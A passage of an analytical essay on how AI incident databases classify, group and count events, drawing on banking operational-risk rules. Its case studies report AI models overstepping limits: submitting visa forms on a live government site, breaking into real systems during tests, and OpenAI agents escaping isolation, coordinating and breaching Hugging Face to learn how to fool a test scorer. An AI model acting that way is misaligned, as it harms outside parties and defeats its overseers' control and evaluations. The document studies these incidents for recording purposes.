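A 2026 case shows why the gap matters. In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) cite a US State Department official who said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications through the public form on the department's website. It submitted one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

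Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It describes a group of cases in which Anthropic's model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have", and the visa applications appear to belong to that group.

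The **event** was an AI model's submission of 20 visa applications to a live government website without permission. Even this description involves a choice of words. According to Curi and colleagues, a White House task force described the incidents that Anthropic had disclosed as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, while Anthropic wrote of "unintended model actions". Fraud implies an intention to deceive, so under Basel's decision tree the editor would have to decide whether the model had that intention before choosing between fraud and an execution error. "Unauthorised submission" avoids the question and would still be correct if an investigation later established the model's intention.

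**Harm.** Nobody has reported any injury or financial loss, and Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Under CSET's framework, the case involves no tangible harm unless someone can point to an observable loss, such as hours of work by officials. In AIID's terms, the applications might be a near harm if the department's decision not to process them prevented damage. A database that sorted only by harm would therefore record almost nothing about the case. Yet the disclosures led the White House to declare that AI companies must report such incidents, so officials evidently thought the event mattered.

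Curi and colleagues give no cause for the incident. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that the model was assigned to complete a practice version of the form. It reports that the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, and the model then submitted incomplete applications on the live site.

That "or" affects where the incident began. If the page failed to load, the first failure was in the test environment, which people had built. If the model closed the page, the first failure was in the model. Either way, the model had access to the live site and carried on after losing the practice form, and Cross blames the persistence that makes such systems useful. So there are at least three possible causes: a faulty test page, an open internet connection and a model that looks for a way round obstacles.

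An editor using MIT's causal taxonomy could defend either "human" or "AI" as the responsible entity. The timing is also hard to classify, because the model was under test but the website was real. With GMF, an editor could enter a technical failure only as "potential". The domain taxonomy is easier to apply because "AI system safety, failures and limitations" covers all three candidates, but it therefore doesn't distinguish between them.

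### When nobody knows the cause

Anyone who proposes a cause field for AI incidents has to answer the objection that public reports seldom reveal causes, so editors will enter guesses that others later count as data. The visa case supports this objection. An editor who had read only Curi and colleagues would have had no cause to enter, and one who then found Cross's article would have had a single secondhand explanation that offered alternative causes.

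Companies with access to all the evidence can also get the cause wrong at first. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because Claude appeared to have believed its targets were simulated.

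By 9 September Anthropic had changed its view and attributed the incidents to biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on) and recklessness. Its researchers had restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the incident and given it clearer signs that the systems were real, but the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. The researchers also looked in the training process for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

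An editor who entered "misconfiguration" as the cause in July would have been correct, but the entry would have been incomplete. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet. If the field accepted only one cause, the editor would have had to delete a correct answer in September to record another.

The usual reply to this objection is that editors can enter "unknown" and revise the entry later. In the visa case, an editor could enter "unknown" on 9 October, add "practice page unavailable, reported by one news site" two days later, and change the entry again if Anthropic published more. GMF's "known" and "potential" labels already mark some of this uncertainty, as long as nobody counts the two together. Each entry would also need a date and a source, so that readers could tell an early guess from the result of an investigation.

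Recording undetermined causes as "unknown" avoids guessing, but it is not enough to establish how common each cause is. Suppose a database has 100 incidents and gives the cause of only 20, of which 12 resulted from the model's own behaviour. The true share caused by model behaviour could be anywhere from 12% to 92%. The 60% share among the known cases is not a reliable estimate, because those cases are unlikely to be typical. They come mostly from companies that investigate their failures and publish the results, while incidents at companies that publish nothing would be recorded as "unknown".

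"Unknown" can also mean that nobody looked for the cause, that a company knows it and refuses to say, or that investigators looked and found no single answer, as Anthropic did with the biased reasoning. An engineer learns something about the incident itself only from the last of these, so it should have its own value. Revising an entry also takes work, and an editor with a queue of new incidents has little reason to reopen an old one unless a new report arrives.

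An optional cause field that defaults to "unknown" would let editors of an AI incident database record the causes companies disclose without having to guess at the rest. Without this field, researchers who want to compare causes across incidents would have to find and read the original reports again. European regulators chose the simpler option of leaving causes out when they revised the Basel categories, but banks lose little by this because they can still look up causes in their own files. An AI incident database usually has no such files.

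## What counts as one event

A database can label every event correctly and still produce misleading totals, because someone has to decide where one event ends and the next begins. Suppose a bank loads a wrong price into its systems and misprices 500 trades, losing €100 on each. A clerk could record this as 500 loss events of €100 each, or as one event of €50,000. The choice can also determine whether the loss reaches a pooled loss database. ORX's members have to report only events that cost €20,000 or more, so they would report the single event but none of the 500.

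### Grouped losses and linked records

Under the rules that Laycock sets out, ORX members group all losses with the same underlying cause and report them as one event. They look for the root event, which is the first event and the one without which none of the related losses would have occurred. In the example, the root event was loading the wrong price. Members also report a single event when a fraudster uses one scheme on many victims, when a technology outage hits several departments, or when many clients demand refunds on the same grounds, even if each client sues separately. The bank that reported 35,000 extra frauds in the 2001 survey might have reported far fewer events under this rule, depending on how many of the frauds were part of the same schemes.

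A person does not count as a common cause. If a clerk mistypes one payment in March and another in June, the bank has two events. But if the clerk made both mistakes because a manager had given wrong instructions, the instructions are the common cause and the bank has one event.

Some events hit several business lines. The bank normally assigns such an event to the line where it began, but a natural disaster or an epidemic does not begin in any of them. In that case the bank may split the amount between business lines and submit several linked records. It may not split an event in any other way, so all the linked records have the same event type. Laycock gives these figures for the disease outbreak in Hong Kong:

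| | Late settlement | Consultants | Disinfection | Linked record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading and sales | €100,000 | €250,000 | €50,000 | €400,000 |
| Retail banking | – | €200,000 | €100,000 | €300,000 |
| Asset management | – | €300,000 | €50,000 | €350,000 |
| Corporate centre | – | €100,000 | €5,000 | €105,000 |
| Whole bank | €100,000 | €850,000 | €205,000 | €1,155,000 |

The bank has one event of €1.155 million, entered as four linked records. An analyst who overlooked the links would count four events averaging about €289,000 and think outbreaks were four times as common and a quarter as expensive as they really were.

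This rule is hard to apply because a bank has to know the cause before it can count events. ORX leaves causes out of its event types but still needs them to group losses. Laycock accepts that a bank may need an investigation to find the root event. The editors of an AI incident database can seldom carry one out.

### Reports, incidents and news stories

AIID separates incidents from the reports about them. Atherton and McGregor describe an incident as the editors' record of a specific event or "traceable episode", which may have many reports attached. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 3,000 reports on just over 750 incidents, or about four each. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), presented at a workshop, put the number of reports at 6,173 by May 2026. A chart of reports instead of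 incidents mostly shows press coverage.

AIID calls a recurring harm a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. Editors list a variant under the first incident instead of giving it a separate number. ORX's grouping is similar but requires only a common cause, so its members group harms as different as late trades and cleaning bills if one outbreak caused both.

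Editors often lack the details they need to apply the rule. Press reports of car crashes, for example, often do not contain enough technical detail to tell the crashes apart. Paeth and colleagues mention that AIID has separate incidents for crashes involving the same car models, but also a single incident for a US regulator's investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is even harder to count. Officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm's harm began or ended, and each family could reasonably count as its own incident. AIID counts the whole scandal as one incident, the same as an offensive machine translation on Facebook about the King of Thailand's birthday.

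AIM leaves the decision to software. OECD treats each cluster of news articles as one event, so a new development in an old story can start a new cluster and therefore a new entry. Both databases also contain composite narratives, which combine many cases or describe a general tendency without any particular case. Mengesha and colleagues found out how much this matters when they searched for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it:

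| Unit | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases behind the AIM entries | 1 | 3 |
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated instances within the AIID incidents | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |

They reduced the 77 entries to three cases by removing the duplicates and composite narratives by hand. The enormous range in the last row comes almost entirely from two composite narratives, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. The same harm rose threefold, sixfold, almost tenfold or at least five-thousandfold, depending on what one counts.

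### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. Each agent was a copy of a model working on its own task, and OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these did most of the damage. They found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, got into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

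Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It then gave access to three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated on the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

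| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Root event | 1 |
| AI model | 2 |
| Organisation affected | 2 to 5, depending on the source |
| Batch of agents | At least 3 |
| Agent that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Action in Hugging Face's log | More than 17,000 |
| AIID incident | 1 |
| AIM entry | At least 10 |

The count by agent changed the most as information came out. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the 700 with the "one or two agents" of earlier accounts, though the attack was the same. The figure also depends on how many copies OpenAI started. Because the agents shared discoveries, tools and instructions, they should not be counted as 700 independent failures. The number of agents and the log of more than 17,000 actions in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) are useful for judging the scale of the attack,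 but neither is a count of events.

The number of victims depends on who qualifies as one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* lists two harmed parties, Hugging Face and OpenAI itself. OpenAI's technical report adds a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose application the agents took over, and the holder of an account at an unnamed storage platform. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) lists Hugging Face and four other platforms. A lawyer or an insurer would want to count victims, since each may have a separate claim.

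OpenAI launched the agents in at least three batches, on 8, 10 and 11 July. Agents in the later batches joined a message board that earlier agents had set up, so the batches, like the agents themselves, were not independent of each other. To find out what each evaluation run contributed, OpenAI could keep a linked record for each run, as a bank does for each business line.

Counting by cause gives one event, but which episodes belong to it is less clear. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and on 4 July their activity brought down the internal server they were using. OpenAI repaired it, and on 8 July the agents escaped through a different flaw. If the escape is the root event, the outage was a separate event. If the root is the way OpenAI trained the model, which may have reinforced this sort of cheating, everything since May is one event. Treating the escape as the root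 is better, because training is a cause in the sense of the previous section, and an editor who traced every incident back to training would record only one incident per model.

The end of the event is just as debatable. On 19 July, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI describes the activity against its own systems as "not part of" the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. That is true, but ORX's rule depends on whether the later damage would have occurred without the earlier event. OpenAI also reports that some of the agents involved on 19 July, which ran on a third model, regained administrator access using material that the earlier agents had left behind, so that part of the activity probably belongs in the group.

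AIID's single record is therefore defensible, but its editors have not treated similar cases the same way. They gave separate numbers to the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, although the cases that Anthropic disclosed in July all involved a misconfigured internet connection. A bank following ORX's rule might well have grouped them. But the agents in those tests did not work together and had different victims, which are reasons to keep the cases separate. Still, comparing the two companies by their number of incidents would mean comparing the editors' decisions about how to count them.

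AIM both split one event across several entries and merged several events into one. It had at least ten entries on the Hugging Face break-in between 21 July and 6 September, starting with OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) followed four days later and attributes the attack to one agent. The entry of 19 August, OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), is about OpenAI's response and adds no new harm. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) merges cases from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. These errors will not cancel out, because a famous case attracts many more follow-up stories than an obscure one.

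### One faulty model, millions of users

The Hugging Face agents worked together, but most AI systems harm people separately. This makes it harder to answer the question Sidhu and colleagues raise, whether to count one incident or thousands. Suppose a tool like the one in Rebecca Green's case adds false statements to the records of 10,000 patients. ORX's rules point to one event, because they group repeated mistakes that result from a flawed product, such as Laycock's example of a bank product that systematically rounds in the bank's favour. But the rules also count one person's separate errors as separate events, and a model that mishears a noisy recording in one clinic and an unusual drug name in another looks rather like the clerk who mistyped two payments.

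A model's errors count as one event if one identifiable defect accounts for them. If an update on 1 March made the tool start inventing drug use, the update is the root event and the resulting errors belong to it, just as the clerk's errors belonged to the wrong instructions. If the tool has always got a small share of sentences wrong for assorted reasons, there is no root event, and grouping the errors anyway would give every product exactly one incident, however long people used it. A model differs from a clerk in that its developer can correct every copy at once, but this is a less useful test, because a developer can also release a generally better model without finding out why the old one made a given mistake.

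Paeth and colleagues point out that a long-running incident may involve several versions of a system. If a developer repairs a defect and a later version brings it back, the release of that version is a new root event. The editors should then open a new record so that readers can see that the repair did not last.

Even correct grouping loses information. The Dutch scandal and the Thai translation each add one to AIID's total. ORX dates a group by its first loss, so under its rule a defect that harmed people from 2023 to 2026 would appear as one event in 2023 and nothing afterwards. Grouping can also conceal missed chances to stop. On 27 June, eleven days before the escape, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and linked it to agents using the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. An editor who merged everything from May to July into one event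 would lose the fact that the problem came back after a warning.

### Two fields instead of one

An AI incident database could avoid much of this by storing the root event and the number of occurrences in separate fields. The first field would identify the failure a record belongs to. The second would give a number with its unit, since 700 agents and five organisations are counts of different things. For the Hugging Face break-in, the editors would enter one root event, the escape of 8 July, and separate figures for agents and organisations. They would file later stories about the attack under the same root event without adding to the count. They would link a composite story to each root event it mentions, or leave it out of the incident count if it describes only a general tendency.

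Many occurrence figures would be guesses, and a guess in a numerical field tends to look like a measurement. Mengesha and colleagues already have a language model estimate a range for each incident, and their range of 10,014–110,025 shows how two entries can outweigh the rest. Editors should therefore enter the number of confirmed occurrences as a minimum, keep any estimate in a separate field, and give a source and date for both. In Green's case, the minimum is one patient. If the company later found that the same defect had caused 400 other false records, an editor could raise the minimum from 1 to 401 without changing the number of incidents.

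## Events on the boundary between categories of risk

Even a bank that groups its losses correctly can count one of them twice if two departments each record it. Suppose a bank lends €2 million to a manufacturer, with the firm's machines as collateral. The bank has to file its claim on the machines in a public register to secure it, but an employee forgets. The manufacturer goes bankrupt, other creditors take the machines and the bank recovers nothing. The credit department records the loss because the borrower did not repay, and the operational risk department records it again because the missed filing made it larger.

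This default is a boundary event because it belongs to both operational risk and another kind of risk, in this case credit risk. Banks have to decide which kind to count it under because they hold capital against each separately. A bank holds capital against the loss twice if both departments include it, and holds none if each leaves it to the other. Laycock therefore gives ORX's members the principle that a firm provides capital for a loss only once.

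### Credit losses and market losses

Banks had long recorded losses from mismanaged collateral in their credit databases, and the Basel Committee left them there in Basel II. These losses count as credit risk in the capital calculation. If a loss is material, the bank must also record it in its operational risk database and flag it with a label that is independent of the record's category. People who study operational failures can then find the loss, but it does not add to operational risk capital.

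The rule for market risk is the opposite. If a trader means to sell shares but buys them, and the price then falls, the bank counts the loss as operational, although a market movement determined its size. Two frauds of equal size can therefore enter different capital calculations. A bank records a credit loss if a borrower uses forged accounts to obtain €10 million and never repays it, but an operational loss if a rogue trader loses the same amount.

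Laycock notes that Basel II contained almost no guidance on the boundary between market and operational risk. ORX wrote its own guidance, which classifies a loss mainly by where the failure occurred. A mistake inside the bank makes the loss operational, but a failure at another company usually does not, unless someone defrauded the bank directly.

| Loss | Capital calculation | ORX record |
|---|---|---|
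| The bank fails to register its collateral | Credit | Yes, with a credit flag |
| A borrower obtains a loan by fraud | Credit | Yes, with a credit flag |
| A trader buys instead of selling | Operational | Yes |
| Fraud at Enron lowers the price of Enron shares the bank owns | Market | No |

Basel III kept both rules. OSFI's *Capital Adequacy Requirements (CAR)* (2023), the rulebook of Canada's bank supervisor, reproduces the current wording. Under the credit rule, banks leave a credit-related operational loss out of their operational loss data only if their credit capital calculation already accounts for it. Otherwise they must include it, so every such loss should be counted in one or the other.

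### Splitting the €2 million

ORX's members review every credit loss above €500,000 for an operational part, and report that part if it comes to €20,000 or more. For the manufacturer's default, the steps are:

1. The loss is €2 million, so the bank has to review it.
2. The machines were worth €600,000. Had the employee registered the claim, the bank would have lost €1.4 million, so the operational part is €600,000.
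3. The bank reports €600,000 to ORX with a credit flag.
4. The full €2 million stays in the credit capital calculation, and nothing goes into the operational one.

Anyone who added up the credit and operational records without looking at the flag would get €2.6 million.

If the bank cannot work out what the machines were worth, it must report the whole €2 million as a flagged event. That is safer than reporting nothing, but here it more than triples the recorded amount. The average size of flagged losses is therefore hard to interpret, because some records contain only the operational part and others contain the entire loan.

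The review threshold also leaves out some events. A €450,000 default caused entirely by a missed filing is too small for compulsory review, yet members must report an ordinary payment error that costs €20,000. Banks may set a lower threshold. At some banks, the team that handles bad loans decides which cases to flag, and Laycock accepts that two banks may classify the same type of loss differently.

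### Losses that belong nowhere else

Strategic and reputational losses raise a different problem. A bank that excludes a bad loan from its operational capital still holds credit capital against it, but if it excludes a failed merger as strategic, no other minimum capital requirement applies.

There are good reasons for the exclusion. Banks take business risks on purpose, and if every disappointing merger counted as an operational failure, the category would cover most of what can go wrong in a company. Reputational damage is also hard to measure. A bank that loses customers after a scandal cannot easily tell how many left because of it and how many left for a better interest rate.

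The losses that ORX's rules exclude may be larger than those they include. If a bank pays a €5 million fine for selling unsuitable investments, and customers who had brought in €20 million a year then leave, the bank reports the fine but not the lost business.

Strategic and operational losses are also hard to separate. Laycock's definition of strategic risk includes "deficient or insufficient implementation of decisions", which sounds very much like a failed process. ORX limits strategic losses to those from conscious decisions that turned out badly without any process failure or breach of guidelines. A project's budget overrun is strategic, but a duplicate payment to one of its suppliers is operational. A loss is also strategic if it was entirely the client's fault and the bank covers it to keep the relationship. If the bank forgets to bill a client for months and then decides to forgive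 the debt, the loss is operational. These examples help, but a bank whose past losses raise its capital requirement still has a reason to describe a failure as a decision.

AI incident databases should not copy the banking rule's exclusion of business decisions. A company may deliberately design a chatbot to keep teenagers talking for as long as possible, and the chatbot may harm some of them while working as intended. A similar rule would exclude that harm because it resulted from a business decision. The OECD's definition avoids this problem because it does not require a malfunction. AI incident databases are not used to set capital requirements, so they can also include harm that nobody can price.

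### Sixteen insurers and 24 test events

Insurers have a similar boundary between operational risk and insurance risk. Insurance risk is the risk that an insurer loses money because its assumptions about prices or reserves prove wrong. If medical centres overbill for routine treatments, the fraud is an operational event, but the insurer sees it as higher claims than it had assumed.

In ORX and KPMG's *Defining the boundary* (2016), sixteen insurers from nine countries described how they handled such events. Half had a definition of a boundary event, and only that half flagged them, using loss thresholds that ranged from €10,000 to €1 million. The insurers that gave figures classed an average of about 29% of their operational losses as boundary events, but individual answers ranged from 2% to 77%. Specialists who discussed the results thought the true share was closer to 40–50% under a broad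 definition. Neither figure is reliable, because there were so few answers and the definitions differed so much.

The survey also asked the insurers to label 24 briefly described events as operational risk, insurance risk, boundary or other. Only nine of the sixteen did so, and no event got the same label from everyone. ORX and KPMG list 13 events on which a majority of respondents and the specialists agreed, but for six of these, fewer than half of the responses chose the agreed label. Of the other 11 events, five were described without necessary details and six divided the respondents. In one of those six, a car insurer lost about 5% of its policies because of an error in its pricing algorithm, which 40% of responses labelled operational risk and another 40% labelled boundary.

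The specialists still thought the effort worthwhile, more for managing risk than for calculating capital. They discussed an insurance product whose design made fraud easy, driving up the insurer's expenses. A closer look at the operational losses showed how to improve the product. They also wanted to agree on a definition early, because banks had struggled to standardise the credit boundary.

### A fake video call and a stolen database

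AI incidents overlap with fraud, cybersecurity, product safety and privacy incidents. An editor first has to decide whether an event involves AI, meaning that someone used an AI system and its use affected what happened.

Suppose an accountant pays out €20 million after the finance director and three colleagues request it on a video call, and all four turn out to be deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). Fraudsters impersonated directors by email long before they could do it on video, so an editor applying AIID's but-for test has to ask whether the accountant would have paid without the deepfakes. The AI made the difference if the call removed doubts the accountant had about an earlier email, but probably not if the accountant had already approved the payment and the call only confirmed the date. Unless somebody recorded the call, the evidence for a deepfake may also come mainly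 from the accountant, who has a strong motive to say the imitation was perfect.

The police would record a deepfake scam call as fraud, as would a bank that refunded the money. The people whose faces the fraudsters copied might complain to a privacy regulator. None of these records would have to mention AI. Mengesha and colleagues examined whether deepfake scams and AI-related cyberattacks were becoming more harmful, but could not classify the trend for either. Attackers do not disclose what tools they use, and failed attacks go unreported. An AI flag in police or bank fraud records could identify many successful attacks that never reach the news, though it would not reveal the failed ones.

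In a data breach, the AI system may be involved in only one of several steps. Suppose an attacker steals an employee's password, logs in to a company's customer service software, tells its AI agent to export 50,000 customer records, and downloads them from a badly secured server. If the employee's account could open the records directly, the agent just saved the attacker some time, and an editor could reasonably leave the case out of an AI incident database. If the agent had access that the employee lacked, the breach depended on the agent. The company's logs would probably show which was true, but companies seldom publish them.

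Even when the agent passes the but-for test, the stolen password and the unsecured server pass it too. Passing is a good reason to include the event in an AI database, but it doesn't show that AI was the main cause. The record should also mention the password and the server, so that readers don't mistake a security failure with three causes for one caused by AI alone.

This breach would interest a cybersecurity agency, a privacy regulator and the agent's developer, who might treat it as a product flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that their scopes overlapped and their categories did not match. The form it examined from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, covers security incidents, while the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University takes vulnerabilities, and AI developers accept reports only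 about their own systems. One form has seven fields and another has 53. Recipients do not normally pass reports on, so a company or researcher who wants to inform all of them has to fill in several forms.

The law can divide an event in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues explain that under the European Union's AI Act, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, while reports about the most powerful general-purpose models go to the EU AI Office. Neither has to publish its reports or combine them with the other's. If a high-risk system fails because of the general-purpose model inside it, each could receive a report of the failure without knowing that the other had one.

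### A lawyer who denies using AI

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a criminal appeal, State v. Smith, in which the defence brief cited two cases that do not exist. The lawyer admitted not checking enough and could not explain how the citations got there, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part. The court removed the citations and the arguments that went with them and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, without deciding where the citations had come from.

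An AI incident tracker run by Axis Intelligence listed the case anyway, as one of 48 incidents, and named generative AI as the system involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) notes that this broke the tracker's own rule, which excludes judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. The entry even reported the lawyer's denial correctly. The tracker's automated check requires an exact quotation from the judgment, but an exact quotation may not support the label.

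The lawyer's denial does not prove that no AI was used, either. Nine months earlier the same court had dealt with a divorce appeal whose brief contained around twenty false or inaccurate citations. The opposing party blamed AI. The lawyer in that case denied it and cited a cracked laptop screen and a mix-up of drafts, but the court said these explanations "lack credibility", according to Mealey's *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer; Explanation For Errors 'Lacks Credibility'* (2026). He later admitted using generative AI, according to *When AI lies* by the compliance training company VinciWorks, and the court suspended him indefinitely.

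ORX's members wait for the court when they do not know whether an operational failure took place, but that would not help here. In *Prososki v. Regan*, the ruling on the divorce appeal, the Nebraska Supreme Court wrote that its analysis was the same whether or not the lawyer had used AI. Lawyers must check their citations in either case, so the court did not need to decide whether AI was used, which is the most important question for an AI database. News reports can make AI use seem established. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) has "AI-authored" in its headline but quotes the court as calling the brief only "potentially AI-generated".

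Some cases are easy. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reported on a New Mexico lawyer who said he had prepared a brief with help from ChatGPT. It contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, and the state's highest court fined him and held him in contempt. Whether the two Nebraska cases belong in a database depends on how much evidence its editors require:

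| Evidence required | New Mexico | Divorce appeal, at the time of the ruling | State v. Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| An admission or an official finding | Include | Exclude | Exclude |
| An allegation by someone involved | Include | Include | Exclude unless someone alleges it |
| False citations alone | Include | Include | Include |

The strictest rule would have excluded the divorce appeal until the lawyer confessed, and most lawyers who deny using AI will presumably never confess. The loosest would count every invented citation as an AI incident. Requiring an allegation of AI use seems best and fits AIID's practice of recording alleged harm, provided that the entry gives the basis for the claim. Legal AI Governance's entry on *Prososki v. Regan* does this, listing the tool as unspecified and recording both the opposing party's allegation and the lawyer's denial.

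Courts could also ask lawyers directly whether they used generative AI. Nebraska's federal district court requires every brief to include a certificate about its use, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The lawyer providing the certificate has the strongest motive to deny using AI, as the divorce appeal shows, but a false certificate would at least give the court a specific false statement to punish.

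### Recording twice, counting once

Banks' treatment of credit losses suggests that when an AI incident also belongs to another field, both fields' databases should record it. Each record would carry a flag for the other field, and anyone who combined the databases' totals would count the incident once. The customer data breach, for example, would appear in both a cybersecurity register and an AI incident database. Security staff could study the stolen password, and AI developers could study the agent, much as a bank's credit and operational risk teams can each use the record of the missed filing.

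Without such a rule, an event may appear in neither database. The editor of an AI incident database may reject the breach as a cybersecurity matter, while a security agency with no field for AI may record only the password problem. In a new area of study, this is probably worse than double counting, because an analyst can remove a duplicate later but can't recover an event that nobody recorded.

The objections to flagging these events are mostly practical. A bank employee can compare credit and operational records because both belong to the bank, but an editor of an AI incident database usually cannot check whether a flagged breach is in a privacy regulator's files. People also leave flags blank, as most banks did in 2001 when the Basel Committee asked them to mark overlapping losses. And if AI systems become part of nearly all office work, nearly every fraud or breach could carry an AI flag,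 and readers would learn very little from it. The but-for test offers some protection against this, but only if editors apply it to the flag as well as to the record.

The Basel Committee could assign collateral failures to credit risk, but no comparable body has the authority to decide whether AI, cybersecurity, fraud or privacy takes precedence when an incident falls under more than one. AI databases need such a ruling less than banks did, however. A bank that counts a loss twice has to hold extra capital, whereas an AI database and a cybersecurity register can both record the same breach, which causes a problem only if someone adds their totals together.

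To combine counts from two databases correctly, an analyst needs a shared identifier in both records as well as flags. Suppose an AI database has 300 incidents, 120 of them with a cybersecurity flag, and a security register has 2,000. The simple sum is 2,300. If the register contains all 120 flagged incidents, the two together cover 2,180 events. If 40 of the 120 never reached the register, the total is 2,220. The flag shows that an incident belongs in the register, but the analyst needs the identifier to tell whether anyone reported it there.

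Longpre and colleagues have built part of what this would require. Their system lets a person fill in one form and send the same machine-readable report to several developers, security organisations and incident databases. Early in the form, the person states whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, so a report can be about an AI incident and a security problem at once. The system does not prepare reports for regulators, and its designers have not yet measured whether it increases reporting. If it succeeds, more databases will hold copies of the same event, and analysts will have to match them before calculating totals.

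To divide a combined total by field, an analyst has to assign each boundary event to one field. The Basel Committee left collateral failures where banks already recorded them, and the same reasoning would put the customer data breach under cybersecurity or privacy, where companies are more likely to have a legal duty to report. AI's share would then look small, so the analyst should also publish the number of AI-flagged events in the other fields. In the example, if all 120 flagged incidents are in the security register, AI would have 180 events of its own and another 120 under cybersecurity.

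## Misclassification and agreement between classifiers

Totals by category are useful only if each record is in the right category. A clerk may misapply a clear rule, and a colleague with the rulebook can correct the record. Sometimes two categories fit the same event, and only the people who wrote the rules can decide between them. In other cases the category depends on a fact that nobody knows yet, so the label may be wrong even if the clerk was careful.

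### A typing error, a rigged benchmark and a dismissed trader

A clerk who types an extra zero makes what bankers call a "fat finger" error. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Union agency that drafts detailed standards for banks, puts such errors under execution, delivery and process management in its *Final Report on the Mandates in the Operational Risk Loss Group* (2025). A colleague who files the loss under system failures because the payment screen accepted the figure has broken the rule.

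Benchmark rigging, in which traders at several banks agree to manipulate a published interest rate in their favour, was harder to classify. The EBA's 2024 draft had one category for breaches of antitrust law and another for improper market practices. Banks pointed out that rigging fitted both, so even someone who knew the two definitions would have had to guess. The EBA merged the categories, but improper market practices can still count as internal fraud.

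A suspected case of rogue trading can be hard to classify because a fact is missing. Laycock's €10 million trading loss is internal fraud only if the trader acted wrongly, which a court may take years to decide. The EBA now lists rogue trading explicitly under internal fraud, which makes the rule clearer but doesn't help a bank find out whether the trader acted wrongly.

### Pairs that banks could not tell apart

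The EBA received nineteen responses to its draft and held a workshop with banks. Many of the comments were about pairs of categories:

| Pair in the 2024 draft | The banks' difficulty | What the EBA did |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust breaches and improper market practices | Benchmark rigging fitted both | Merged them |
| Improper marketing and poor sales service | Staff would struggle to separate them, yet they belonged to different event types | Merged them under clients, products and business practices |
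| IT failures that affect transactions and other IT failures | Banks saw no need to file some of them under execution | Put them all under system failures |
| Cyberattacks and IT failures | The source of a loss can be hard to establish | Replaced the cyberattack category with a flag |
| Intentional and accidental money laundering | Banks rarely know the intent | Dropped the distinction |

Banks objected most strongly to the last pair. Under the draft, intentional money laundering was "internal fraud", while accidental money laundering came under "clients, products and business practices". Risk managers would seldom know whether the laundering was intentional when they recorded the event, and might never find out. They would have to investigate events one by one and move records between categories as evidence came in. Banks also saw a legal risk in classifying their own employees' actions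 as intentional.

The EBA accepted this and adopted a general rule that intent counts only if the bank can identify it objectively. A money laundering failure now goes under clients, products and business practices unless there is evidence of fraud. The rule should make labels more stable, but it limits the internal fraud category to fraud that banks can demonstrate, which may be much less than the fraud that took place. If two banks have equally dishonest staff, the one that investigates more thoroughly will report more internal fraud.

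Editors who classify AI incidents could use the same rule for the question about intent in MIT's causal taxonomy. An editor who had read only news reports about the 20 visa applications would enter "unknown".

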